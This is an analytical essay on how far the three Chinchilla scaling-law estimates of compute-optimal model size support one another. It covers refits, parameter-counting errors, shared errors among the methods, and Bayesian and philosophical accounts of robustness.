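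Li and colleagues also refitted three sets of runs, including the 245 recovered Chinchilla points, changing one fitting choice at a time. Three of their results are relevant to the Chinchilla case.

The fitted values can depend on where the search starts. On the recovered Chinchilla points, a search that started from the published 2022 values ended almost exactly there, although a full grid of starting points found a better fit. An analyst who used the published values as a reasonable first guess would therefore have appeared to confirm them.

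The range of the data can also determine the fitted optimum. When the researchers kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted laws put the optimum below 18 at budgets above 10²² FLOPs. When they kept only runs with at least 22, the fitted optimum was above 22. A study that trains only near the expected ratio may therefore get that ratio back.

Finally, some later studies force α and β to be equal. This implies *a* = 0.5 whatever the data are, so a fit with this restriction cannot provide evidence that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Restricted fits gave laws close to the published Chinchilla law on all three sets of runs. With α and β free, the fits did so on only one of the three, and not on the recovered Chinchilla points.

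Changing the objective mattered less than most other choices in these tests, but the recommended amounts of data still varied widely. Researchers have not settled which objective is best. Mlodozeniec and Frei informally observe that fits using errors in log loss extrapolate better than fits using errors in the raw loss. The simplified two-number search requires squared errors in the raw loss, so by their account it is more reliable but may use a worse objective.

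### Fits that match the data and diverge beyond it

Even with the runs, formula and objective fixed, many sets of parameter values may fit almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei call this the *Rashomon effect*, a term the statistician Leo Breiman used. In their October 2026 study, fits at least as good as the standard one differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for a given loss.

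Those figures come from four sets of training runs: 123 from Chinchilla, 133 from Llama 3, 149 from a study by Apple researchers and 81 from Delphi, an open collection of models. By the usual criterion, an analyst would have no reason to prefer the standard fit to the alternatives. The search for extreme fits was not exhaustive, so the true ranges are at least as wide as those found.

Factors this large are possible because the loss flattens out as it approaches E. On the refitted Chinchilla surface, the part of the loss above E shrinks as C^−0.178 along the optimal line. Suppose two fits share this term but differ by 0.05 in E, so that a target loss is 0.10 above the minimum in one and 0.15 above it in the other. The compute needed to reach the target then differs by

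(0.15/0.10)^(1/0.178) ≈ 10.

The refit's standard error for E is 0.03, so a difference of 0.05 is not extreme.

Part of the spread comes from imperfect searches, because fewer alternatives would match a standard fit that had a lower penalty. Denser grids of starting points usually narrowed the range, though on the Llama 3 runs a grid of 32 points found a better fit than one of 3,125. An example with ten invented observations and a simpler three-parameter formula shows that ambiguity can remain even after a nearly perfect search. Two fits, both proven to be within 1% of the lowest possible penalty, differed by a factor of 75 in the compute they predicted for a given loss. The example was designed to be ambiguous, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

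These factors describe predictions of the loss for models with 20 tokens per parameter. They do not show that the best model size is uncertain by a factor of 14 or more. E has no direct effect on the best division of compute, and two fits could give very different predictions of how far the loss will fall but similar optimal model sizes. The study did not report the range of *a* among its near-equal fits, which would be most relevant to Chinchilla.

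How well the data determine the division of compute depends on which runs a team chooses to train. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, analyzed the case in which every run has the same ratio of tokens to parameters. If that ratio is 20 and both exponents are 0.35, the formula becomes

L = E + (A + B/20^0.35)/N^0.35.

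Only the sum in the brackets affects the predictions. Since 20^0.35 is about 2.85, A = 400 and B = 571 give a sum of 600, and so do A = 500 and B = 285. Both pairs predict the same loss for every run in the study, but their optimal model sizes at any budget differ by a factor of 3.7. If α and β differ slightly, the two terms are distinguishable in principle, but only barely, and less so as the difference shrinks.

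The remedy is to train at widely different ratios. In experiments with models of 5 to 77 million parameters, Kricheli and colleagues found that designs with varied ratios predicted the losses of new runs better than designs with fixed ratios in 97% of comparisons. They also derived a test of whether a study's ratios are spread widely enough to tell A and B apart. Of the 24 published designs they tested, 13 failed. The Chinchilla design passed with more than five times the required spread, using 151 different ratios between 0.04 and 341.

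The Chinchilla data are therefore better suited to Approach 3 than those of many later studies, although passing the test does not guarantee precise values for A and B. The data term varies most at low ratios, so separating the effect of model size from that of data depends heavily on the runs with very little text. The formula fits those runs worst, and they include the five that the refit left out.

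## Listing what the three methods share

Comparing methods reveals an error only if it affects them differently. A *shared error* shifts all the estimates together, so they still agree but are wrong, while an *own error* shifts one estimate away from the others. Judging how far the three Chinchilla estimates support one another therefore starts with listing what went into them and which estimates would change if each item were wrong.

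| Item | Methods that depend on it | Estimates an error would move |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of the training runs | All; Approach 3 reuses the runs of the other two | Approach 3 and whichever other method used the run |
| Training text and tokenizer | All | All three |
| Learning rates, schedules, batch sizes | All | All three |
| Parameter counts | All | All three, by different amounts |
| Compute counts | Full count in Approaches 1 and 2, 6ND in Approach 3 | Those that use the faulty count |
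| Power law beyond the tested range | All | All three |
| The research team | All | Any or all |
| Picking the lowest training curve | Approach 1 | Approach 1 |
| Parabola | Approach 2 | Approach 2 |
| Additive loss formula | Approach 3 | Approach 3 |
| Numerical search | Approach 3 | Approach 3 |

### The training runs

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that the approaches agree "despite using different fitting methodologies and different trained models". The fitting methods do differ, but only Approaches 1 and 2 could have used different trained models, because Approach 3 fits the final losses from both. The team did not report whether those two shared any runs. If Approach 1 used about 168 runs, as the list of model sizes suggests, more than 230 of the 400 runs would be left for Approach 2, so the overlap was probably small.

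Suppose one large model in Approach 2 ends with a loss slightly too low by chance. The parabola's lowest point then moves towards larger models. The same run also enters the fit of Approach 3 and tilts the surface the same way, though less, because it is one point among 400 and the Huber penalty limits its influence. Chance errors in Approach 3 therefore tend to go in the same direction as those in the other two methods. This makes close agreement less impressive than it would be between separate sets of runs, and a large gap more suspicious, because methods that use the same losses are less likely to differ by chance.

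### Text and training settings

All the main scaling runs used MassiveText, DeepMind's mixture of web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia. If this text favored large models, all three estimates of *a* would be too high. The team repeated Approach 2 on web pages and on code, but this is only a limited check because both collections are parts of MassiveText, each repeat used only four compute budgets, and the tokenizer stayed the same. The repeats suggest that the choice of text shifts *a* by a few hundredths, but they do not test anything else on the list.

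All three methods also use the smoothed training loss, which matches the loss on unseen text only if a run does not repeat its data.

All three methods also depend on matching the learning-rate schedule to the run length. This includes Approach 1, because the lowest-loss points it selects come from nearly finished runs. The maximum learning rate fell from 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest models to 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ for the largest, and the team took batch sizes from existing rules of thumb. If these settings suited large models better than small ones, the small models would end with higher losses than they could have reached, and all three methods would recommend models that are too large.

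Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, measured how much such settings can matter. They trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and estimated *a* by Approach 1 under four training schemes:

| Learning rate | Schedule | *a* |
|---|---|---|
| The same for all sizes | Constant | 0.58 |
| Best for each size | Constant | 0.49 |
| Best for each size | One cosine schedule per size | 0.46 |
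| Best for each size | Six cosine schedules of different lengths per size | 0.49 |

Using one learning rate for every model size raised *a* by 0.09, about twice the gap between Approaches 1 and 3 in 2022. The schedule had less effect. The Chinchilla team had partly attributed Kaplan's high exponent to using a single schedule length, but here switching from one length to several raised the exponent slightly. A training setting can therefore change *a* by more than the methods differ, although five models this small are not enough to estimate how large the effects would be at Chinchilla's scale.

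### Counting the parameters

All three methods need the number of parameters in each model, and the Chinchilla paper leaves some doubt about it. It lists 50 models with their parameter counts and their dimensions. Schaeffer and colleagues recalculated the counts from the dimensions with a standard formula, which adds up

- the embedding matrix, which turns each token into a list of numbers (vocabulary size × model width),
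- four attention matrices per layer,
- two feed-forward matrices per layer.

The formula's count differs from the listed count for all 50 models, by 3.6% to 15.2% and 7.4% on average. The largest model has 16.18 billion parameters in the list and 14.95 billion by the formula. With five attention matrices per layer instead of four, the formula reproduces 44 of the 50 listed counts. The models may actually have a fifth matrix, since some ways of encoding the distance between tokens need an extra one in each layer.

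The optimum stays near 20 tokens per parameter with any of these counts because the differences are roughly proportional. If every count is too high by a factor c, multiplying A by c^α gives the same predicted losses. The exponents α and β do not change, so *a* does not change either. The optimal ratio of tokens to parameters falls by a factor of about c, so counts that are 7% too high lower a ratio of 20 to about 18.7.

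Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts, and adding a constant to every count did far more damage. As the constant increased from −40 million to +40 million, α rose from 0.20 to 0.48, while β showed no trend. With the refit's β of 0.366, this lowers *a* from 0.65 to 0.43. When *a* is 0.65, model size should grow almost twice as fast as the data on a logarithmic scale, but when it is 0.43, model size should grow more slowly than the data.

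An added constant does this because it changes small models much more than large ones. Adding 40 million parameters nearly doubles the smallest model, which has 42 million, but adds only 0.4% to a model with 10 billion. If the true size term falls as N^−α, its slope against the distorted count N + c is

α × (N + c)/N.

For c = 40 million, the slope is 1.95 × α at the smallest model and almost exactly α at 10 billion parameters. A single exponent fitted to the whole range is therefore too high. Unless they were very large, random errors in the counts mainly widened the intervals.

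Leaving out the embedding matrix produces a similar distortion. In the Chinchilla family, this matrix holds about 39% of the smallest model's parameters and 1% of the largest model's. Kaplan and colleagues left out both this matrix and the position embeddings. In a comparison by Porian and colleagues, this convention understates a 5-million-parameter model by 93.5% and a 902-million-parameter model by 8.4%.

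Schaeffer and colleagues reran only Approach 3, but the effect on Approach 2 can be calculated. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best sizes for its nine budgets range from 224 million to 5 billion parameters. Subtracting 40 million from each, with compute still counted correctly, raises the slope of the line through them from 0.50 to 0.53. The same subtraction raises the Approach 3 estimate more, from about 0.51 to 0.65, because Approach 3 fits all the runs, including the smallest models, while Approach 2 fits its line only to the best sizes. A large error of this kind would therefore make the methods disagree, but a small one could shift their estimates in the same direction and go unnoticed.

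### Counting the compute

The three methods do not count compute in the same way. For Approaches 1 and 2, the DeepMind team added up the operations in each part of the network, while Approach 3 finds its optimum with C = 6ND. The full count is 1.10 times 6ND for a model with 305 million parameters and 0.99 times for one with 6.8 billion, which makes a small difference to *a*. If data and model size both grow by a factor of 22.3 over this range, 6ND grows by a factor of 497 and the full count by about 447. The exponent is then

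log 22.3 / log 447 ≈ 0.509

instead of 0.500. This could account for about a fifth of the 2022 gap between Approaches 1 and 3.

All three methods use the same figure for Gopher's compute budget. The Chinchilla team projected every estimate to 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, but its own more accurate count is 6.3 × 10²³. Using the higher figure would raise the recommended model size by 4% to 5% under each method. That change is harmless, but comparing the three estimates could not have revealed the discrepancy.

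### How a shared count misled an earlier study

Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 is a much more serious example. Pearce and Song asked what the Chinchilla team would have found if it had left embeddings out of its parameter counts, as Kaplan did, and studied models as small as Kaplan's.

They began with the relation between the two counts. In a family of models with a fixed ratio of width to depth, the number of parameters outside the embeddings, n, grows with the cube of the width. The embedding matrix grows only in proportion to the width, and so with the cube root of n. Fitting this to the Chinchilla models gave

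N = n + 47,491 × n^(1/3),

where N is the total. Pearce and Song put this expression into the Chinchilla loss formula and solved for the best n at each level of compute, with compute also counted without embeddings. The answer is no longer a power law, so its exponent depends on the size of the model. With the values from the 2024 refit, their equation gives:

| Parameters outside the embeddings | Embeddings as a share of the total | Local exponent |
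|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| Very large | Near 0% | 0.51 |

They then simulated training curves for 20 models ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion, the range Kaplan used, and applied Approach 1. This gave an exponent of 0.78 with the refit's values and 0.74 with the 2022 values, although the formulas that generated the curves imply 0.51 and 0.46.

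A second method would not have exposed the problem. Approach 2 is based on the same lowest losses at the same levels of compute, so it would also give an exponent far above 0.51 on these simulated models. Similarly, the two methods Kaplan and colleagues used in the original study agreed closely, giving 0.73 and 0.71, but both used models of the same small sizes and left embeddings out of the parameter count.

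Kaplan and colleagues had a sensible reason to leave embeddings out of their parameter counts, since including them made the loss seem to depend on the number of layers as well as on model size. Without embeddings, models of different depths fell on a single curve. This cleaner trend made the fits look more trustworthy, but the exponent it gave did not hold for larger models.

Pearce and Song also tested the explanation on their five real models. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Both estimates used the same runs, text and fitting method, so the difference came only from which parameters were counted.

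Their paper concludes that it reaffirms Chinchilla's exponents, but the simulation cannot support this because it starts from Chinchilla's formula. It also applies the formula to models far smaller than any DeepMind trained. The 0.49 is new evidence from another team and another collection of text, but only for models with fewer than 5 million parameters.

The Chinchilla team avoided this mistake because it counted the embeddings and most of its models were large enough that embeddings made up only a small fraction of the parameters. Its three methods could still share another condition that biases them all.

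### The power law and the team

All three methods extrapolate along a power law, despite the bend in the frontier. Suppose the true slope were 0.50 up to the largest budget in Approach 2 and 0.46 beyond it. Gopher's budget is about 190 times larger, so extending the first slope that far would overestimate the best model size by a factor of 190^0.04, or about 1.2. Approaches 1 and 2 would make almost the same error, since both fit a straight line over a similar range. Approach 3 cannot represent a bend, because its formula always produces a power law.

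The three methods also share a research team, whose influence is harder to assess than that of the other shared items. The same people chose the architecture and training settings, processed the losses and interpreted the results. A mistake in the code that smoothed the losses, for instance, could have affected all three estimates. The team also knew all three answers when it explained why the third was lower. Analysts who had seen only the third result would have had to judge it by how well the formula fitted the data, rather than by its distance from the other two.

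### Errors that belong to one method

The early stop in the numerical search affected only Approach 3, because the other two methods use no such search. It changed only that method's estimate, so comparing the three estimates could reveal the error. An error in the recorded losses, which all three methods use, might have moved all three estimates together and left no gap for readers to notice.

The parabola bias that Czech and colleagues found also affects only one method. It can leave the exponent *a* unchanged, so readers who compare exponents may miss it and would have to compare the recommended sizes instead.

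Approach 3 also depends on an assumption that the 2024 refit kept. Its formula, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, adds a size term and a data term, and any such formula implies that extra text lowers the loss of a large model by exactly as much as that of a small one. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 404 published runs, with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The estimated benefit of extra text changed with model size across the whole range of runs, and larger models usually gained more.

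Videau and colleagues, who work at Meta, therefore proposed

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E,

which is the Chinchilla formula when k = 1. When they held back the largest models and predicted their losses, the average error fell from 1.48% with the Chinchilla formula to 0.47% with theirs. The two formulas also recommend different ratios of tokens to parameters, and the recommendations drift apart until they differ by a factor of 100 at the compute budgets of the largest current models.

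Approaches 1 and 2 do not use the additive formula, so they provide a check on it. On the Chinchilla runs, they give 67 and 63 billion parameters at Gopher's budget, close to the 72 billion from the corrected Approach 3. This is reasonable evidence that the additive assumption did not badly distort the optimum at that budget. It provides little evidence about budgets hundreds of times larger, where the corrected fit is very uncertain.

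### How independent the 2024 refit was

Besiroglu and colleagues wrote new code for their 2024 refit and ran the search until it converged. For the bootstrap, they used a different search routine from DeepMind's. Their result therefore did not depend on the fault in the original program. But their 240 data points came from DeepMind's runs, so the text, training settings and parameter counts were the same, and they also kept DeepMind's loss formula and Huber threshold. A bias in any of these would have carried over into the refit.

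Besiroglu and colleagues cite the match with Approaches 1 and 2 in support of their refit, which is reasonable if the question is whether they carried out Approach 3 correctly. A misread axis or another failed search could have spoiled their fit without affecting the DeepMind team's estimates from Approaches 1 and 2. The shared runs even help with this check, because any bias in the training settings affects all three estimates and largely cancels when they are compared. A remaining gap would therefore point to a problem in one of the analyses.

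This agreement is much weaker evidence that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio for language models in general, because the refit uses the same training runs as Approaches 1 and 2. If DeepMind's learning rates had favored large models enough to raise *a* by 0.05 in every method, a correct refit would reproduce that bias and still agree with the other two approaches.

It is circular to accept the refit because it matches Approaches 1 and 2 and then cite it as separate proof that those two are right. The choice of runs carries the same risk. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five outliers for a reason that did not depend on the other methods. Leaving them out because the remaining runs gave a ratio near 20 would have built the agreement into the result.

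Several later studies share this dependence. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that developers can still rely on Chinchilla's recommendations, but they used the same recovered losses. They showed that one possible error, in the parameter counts, would have had to be large or uneven to change the answer. They added no new training runs, so they would also have missed a bias in DeepMind's text or training settings.

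## Calculating what agreement adds when errors are shared

A list of shared items shows where a common error could enter. How much that error would reduce the value of the agreement depends on its size relative to each method's own error, and a simple mathematical model makes this relation exact.

### Three estimates with a common error

Suppose each method's estimate of the exponent *a* is

estimate = true value + s + e,

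where s is the shared error, identical for all three methods, and e is the method's own error. Over many imagined repeats of the study, both average zero and are unrelated. Their standard deviations, or typical sizes, are σ_s and σ_e.

Averaging the three estimates leaves s untouched, because every estimate contains the same s, while the own errors partly cancel. The variance of the average (its squared standard error) is therefore

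σ_s² + σ_e²/3.

Adding methods shrinks only the second term. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the harm from correlation between experts as constant, however many experts join.

The correlation between the errors of two methods is the shared part of the variance,

ρ = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_e²).

If v is the total variance of one estimate, the variance of the average becomes v × (1 + 2ρ)/3. The average of m independent methods would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of methods*,

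m = 3/(1 + 2ρ).

For n methods the formula is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ.

| ρ | Three methods count as | Ten methods count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived these limits for estimates with correlated errors and called them "remarkably low".

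As an illustration, take a shared error of 0.03 and own errors of 0.015, which gives ρ = 0.8. One method alone has a standard error of 0.034. The average of three has

√(0.03² + 0.015²/3) ≈ 0.031,

whereas an analyst who assumed independence would divide 0.034 by √3 and get 0.019. A hundred methods applied to the same runs would still leave an error of 0.030. One method applied by each of two teams, with unrelated shared errors, would bring it down to 0.024.

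The effective number compares the three methods with a single one, so a value of 1.15 means that any one of them would have done nearly as well as all three. A low value does not mean that the estimate is poor. If each method's own errors in this example fell to zero, ρ would rise to 1 and the effective number would fall to 1, but the estimate would be slightly better.

### The shared error cancels in a comparison

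Subtracting one estimate from another removes both the true value and the shared error:

estimate 1 − estimate 2 = e₁ − e₂.

If each method's own error is 0.015, the typical gap between two methods is 0.015 × √2 ≈ 0.021, whether the shared error is 0.003 or 0.3. The spread between methods therefore measures only their own errors. An analyst who estimated the uncertainty of the average from that spread would get 0.015/√3 ≈ 0.009, less than a third of the correct 0.031.

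Kaplan's two methods are a real case: their estimates differed by only 0.02, although both were probably more than 0.2 too high.

A shared error that moves all the estimates equally cannot create a gap between them. A gap too large for the methods' own errors to explain therefore suggests that one of the analyses has a fault or that those errors are larger than the analysts stated. In 2022, Approaches 1 and 3 differed by 0.0435, or 7.9 standard errors by the published intervals.

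Later work gives a better estimate of the third method's own error. Besiroglu and colleagues put its standard error at 0.018. In *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, Sun and Xiao (2026) decoded 115 training runs from a different Chinchilla figure and refitted the formula. Their interval for *a* is about 0.045 wide and centered near 0.50, which again implies a standard error of about 0.018. They also reproduced the narrow 2022 interval by using a common shortcut, starting the fit to every resample from the parameters of the same finished fit.

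With standard errors of 0.018 for Approach 3 and the published 0.0055 for Approach 1, the standard error of the gap is 0.019, and the 2022 gap shrinks from 7.9 standard errors to 2.3. Chance would produce a gap that large in about one study in 50. The figure of 2.3 may be too low, because Approach 3 reuses Approach 1's runs and some of the shared chance error cancels, or too high, because Approach 1's interval may have been too narrow. Most of the apparent contradiction came from Approach 3's false interval, though its estimate was also doubtful. After the refit, the gap is 0.013, or 0.7 standard errors.

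A gap between the estimates does not show which method is faulty. Approach 2's estimate of 0.49 is closer to Approach 1's, but its standard error is 0.028, so a result of 0.49 is only about 1.9 times as likely if the true value is 0.50 as it is if the true value is 0.4565. The impossible width of Approach 3's interval was much better evidence of a fault than the agreement between the other two methods.

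### The same problem in terms of odds

Many readers want to know how much more they should believe a claim, such as "the best exponent is near 0.5". Bayes' rule answers this with odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. New evidence multiplies the odds by

(probability of the evidence if the claim is true) / (probability of the evidence if it is false).

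Suppose, again for illustration, that a method gives an answer near 0.5 with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. One such answer multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Three independent such answers multiply the odds by 4.5³ ≈ 91, which turns even odds into a probability of 98.9%.

Now add a 20% chance of a shared fault that makes every method give an answer near 0.5 whatever the truth. Three matching answers can then arise from the fault or from three working methods:

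- if the claim is true, with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9³ = 0.783,
- if it is false, with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2³ = 0.206.

When all three methods agree, the likelihood ratio is 3.8, which turns even odds into a probability of 79%. One method alone gives a ratio of (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9)/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 2.6, or a probability of 72%. Two agreeing methods give a ratio of 3.7, so the third adds almost nothing.

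The result depends heavily on the chance of a shared fault:

| Chance of a shared fault | One answer multiplies the odds by | Three answers multiply them by | Probability after three, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5 | 91 | 98.9% |
| 1% | 4.3 | 41 | 97.6% |
| 5% | 3.8 | 13 | 93% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 7.1 | 88% |
| 20% | 2.6 | 3.8 | 79% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 63% |

Even a 1% chance of a fault removes more than half of the multiplier. The probability of matching answers is at most 1 if the claim is true and at least the chance of the fault if it is false, so a 20% chance of a fault limits the multiplier to 1/0.2 = 5 for any number of methods. With such a fault possible, more accurate methods add little. If each method's probability of giving a false answer near 0.5 were 0.1 instead of 0.2, three independent answers would multiply the odds by 729 instead of 91, but with the 20% chance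 of a fault, the multiplier would rise only from 3.8 to 3.9.

Agreement is also evidence for the fault. If the claim starts at even odds, three matching answers raise the probability of the fault from 20% to 40%, because methods without the fault would sometimes disagree. With enough methods, this effect outweighs the support that further agreement adds, and ten unanimous answers would multiply the odds on the claim by only 2.4, less than one answer does.

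In *Too good to be true*, Gunn and colleagues (2016) found the same reversal in a model of police line-ups. They used experimental estimates that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, and assumed that witnesses at a badly run line-up pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If 1% of line-ups are badly run and half of suspects are guilty, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses, then declines as more witnesses agree.

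This calculation suggests how much the 2024 repair of Chinchilla's third fit could add. If the original fit gave no information, readers in 2022 had two working methods, and the refit supplied the third. That assumption is too harsh, since the original formula still described the losses fairly well. With that assumption, the repair would raise the multiplier from 20 to 91 if the methods were independent, but only from 3.7 to 3.8 if there were a 20% chance of a shared fault.

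### What the model leaves out

Nobody has measured ρ for the Chinchilla methods. Researchers can measure it where many questions have trusted answers, as when language models judge other models' output. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges' choices between pairs of responses with reference answers. Three leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.56, so they counted as 1.41 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models judging whether one sentence follows from another counted as 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models'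 errors on numerical estimates, so 30 estimates counted as 1.65 independent ones.

These values do not apply to scaling-law methods, though they show that sources with different makers can have strongly correlated errors. Chinchilla applied its methods to a single question whose true answer is unknown. Researchers could estimate a correlation from simulations with a known answer, but only for the errors they chose to simulate.

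The spread between separate studies gives a rough idea of how large ρ might be. Excluding Kaplan's, the six estimates for ordinary transformers trained on text in a table of published exponents compiled by Czech and colleagues are 0.450, 0.458, 0.49, 0.524, 0.575 and 0.578. Their standard deviation is 0.056. Subtracting the variance due to a method's own error, using the published figure of 0.028 for Approach 2, leaves a standard deviation of about 0.05. Some of that is error shared by all the methods within a study, and some is real variation between text datasets.

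The real differences count as error for a laboratory that wants to apply DeepMind's exponent to its own text, but not for someone asking only about DeepMind's text. If all of the 0.05 counts, the methods' own errors of 0.018 to 0.028 put ρ between 0.76 and 0.89, and the three methods are worth 1.1 to 1.2 independent ones. If only half of the variance counts, they are worth 1.2 to 1.35. Six studies, three of them by DeepSeek, cannot support a more precise estimate.

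The model also assumes that a shared error moves every estimate equally, but a constant mistake in the parameter counts, for example, would move Approach 3's estimate more than Approach 2's. Such an error cancels only in part when the estimates are compared, and it can make the methods disagree. The bend in the data that Hoffmann and colleagues blamed for Approach 3's low estimate would be an error of this kind.

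A single value of ρ also doesn't show which methods share errors. Approach 3 probably has more in common with each of Approaches 1 and 2 than they have with each other. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

The odds calculation simplifies more severely, because it assumes that a fault is either absent or completely determines the estimates. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that real biases come in all sizes and that the calculation's result then depends heavily on how common each size is. For example, a poorly chosen learning rate might move *a* by a few hundredths, and the methods could still distinguish 0.5 from 0.73.

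A decisive fault could also have produced some other answer, as Kaplan's way of counting parameters did. With a 20% chance of a decisive fault, three matching answers multiply the odds by 11 instead of 3.8 if only a quarter of such faults would produce answers near 0.5.

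## Deciding which methods count as independent

Nobody has measured how strongly the errors of the three Chinchilla methods are correlated, so readers have to judge whether the methods are independent from how they work. Philosophers of science, who have studied this problem for decades, call a result *robust* when different methods all reach it, but they disagree about how the methods must differ for their agreement to count as evidence for the result.

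### Separate routes and shared links

*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) describes robustness analysis in four steps. An analyst compares several independent ways of deriving or measuring something, identifies what stays the same across them, finds the conditions under which it does, and explains any exceptions. If each of m independent methods gives a false result with probability p, they all fail with probability p^m. Three methods that each fail one time in ten would all fail only one time in a thousand. A single chain of reasoning, by contrast, becomes less reliable as it grows, because m steps that are each sound with probability 1 − p are all sound with probability (1 − p)^m.

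Each Chinchilla method is a chain, and the three chains share most of their links. Suppose each method depends on six shared items, such as the training settings and the parameter counts, and on one item of its own, such as the parabola. If each item has a 5% chance of being wrong, one method is sound with probability 0.95⁷, or about 70%. With all three methods, the probability that at least one is sound rises only to

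0.95⁶ × (1 − 0.05³) ≈ 73.5%.

Three chains with no shared links would bring it to 97%.

Wimsatt warned that analysts often presume independence without checking it, which produces illusory robustness. His main example is group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups of organisms as well as on individuals. In 1978, the biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of group selection, and almost all predicted that it would rarely matter. But in Wade's own experiments with flour beetles, group selection was strong enough to overwhelm individual selection in the opposite direction. The models relied on a common set of five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all five.

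Some of the biologists who built these models were sympathetic to group selection and others were skeptical, but their models were still not independent. One team designed and ran all three Chinchilla methods, so those methods lacked even the safeguard of using different researchers.

### What follows from a shared core

The biologist Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, proposed comparing simplified models that make different assumptions, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that models with a common biological assumption are not independent. They also argued that a result shared by all the models must be true if at least one model is known to be true. If all the models are false, or if nobody knows whether any is true,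 their agreement does not establish the result.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that a useful model is usually part true and part false. He divided each model into a core C, which all the models share, and a variable part V, which differs between them. If C leads to the result R when combined with every admissible V, then C alone implies R. If the list of variable parts is incomplete, testing a wider range of them increases confidence that R depends only on C.

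The three Chinchilla methods share the same training runs, text, settings and parameter counts, but differ in how they find the best model size. Their agreement therefore supports an exponent *a* near 0.5 if the runs are representative and correctly recorded, but it does not show that the runs are representative.

In *Robustness Analysis*, Weisberg (2005) defends this kind of conditional conclusion with models of predators and prey. In the simplest model, both populations rise and fall forever, and a pesticide that kills both species increases the prey relative to the predators. Adding a limit on the growth of the prey population removes the endless cycles but keeps the pesticide effect. The endless cycles therefore depend on a detail of the simplest model, while the pesticide effect comes from the structure both models share. Researchers still need observations to find out whether a real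 population has that structure.

### Independence as a matter of probability

Two good methods should not be independent in the ordinary sense, because both respond to the truth and so will tend to agree. A better definition asks whether their results are independent once the truth is fixed. For a claim H and two results R₁ and R₂, this requires both

- P(R₁ and R₂ | H) = P(R₁ | H) × P(R₂ | H),
- P(R₁ and R₂ | not H) = P(R₁ | not H) × P(R₂ | not H).

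Using different materials or procedures does not guarantee that two methods are independent. Suppose each method supports a claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. One supporting result then doubles the odds on the claim. Now suppose the methods err independently when the claim is true, but support a false claim only through a shared bias that affects both at once. Both support a true claim with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and a false one with probability 0.3, so two supporting results multiply the odds by only 1.2. The second result lowers the odds because, given the first, it is certain if the claim is false but has a probability of only 0.6 if the claim is true.

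Approaches 1 and 2 appear to share few training runs, so their chance errors are mostly separate and they probably come close to meeting the first condition. They may well not meet the second, because if the true exponent is not near 0.5 and unsuitable learning rates shift Approach 1's estimate to 0.5, they probably shift Approach 2's estimate there as well. Approach 3 is doubtful on both conditions because it reuses the other methods' runs.

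### When one method can confirm more than two

Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* models hypothesis tests that use possibly unreliable instruments. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) found that evidence from a single instrument can confirm a hypothesis more strongly than evidence from several independent ones.

This depends on what an unreliable instrument does. In their model, it answers at random. Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case it always reports the truth, and that an unreliable one says "yes" 20% of the time whatever the truth. If one instrument says "yes" twice, the odds on the hypothesis are multiplied by

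(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2²) / (0.8 × 0.2²) = 7.25.

Two independent instruments that each say "yes" once multiply the odds by

[(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2)]² ≈ 5.06.

The single instrument does better because a random one would seldom say "yes" twice, so the repetition suggests that the instrument is reliable.

Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, treated unreliable sources as systematically biased instead. A biased source gives the same answer every time, so its second "yes" adds nothing:

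| Source of two "yes" answers | Unreliable sources answer at random | Unreliable sources are biased |
|---|---|---|
| One instrument, used twice | 7.25 | 2.25 |
| Two independent instruments | 5.06 | 5.06 |

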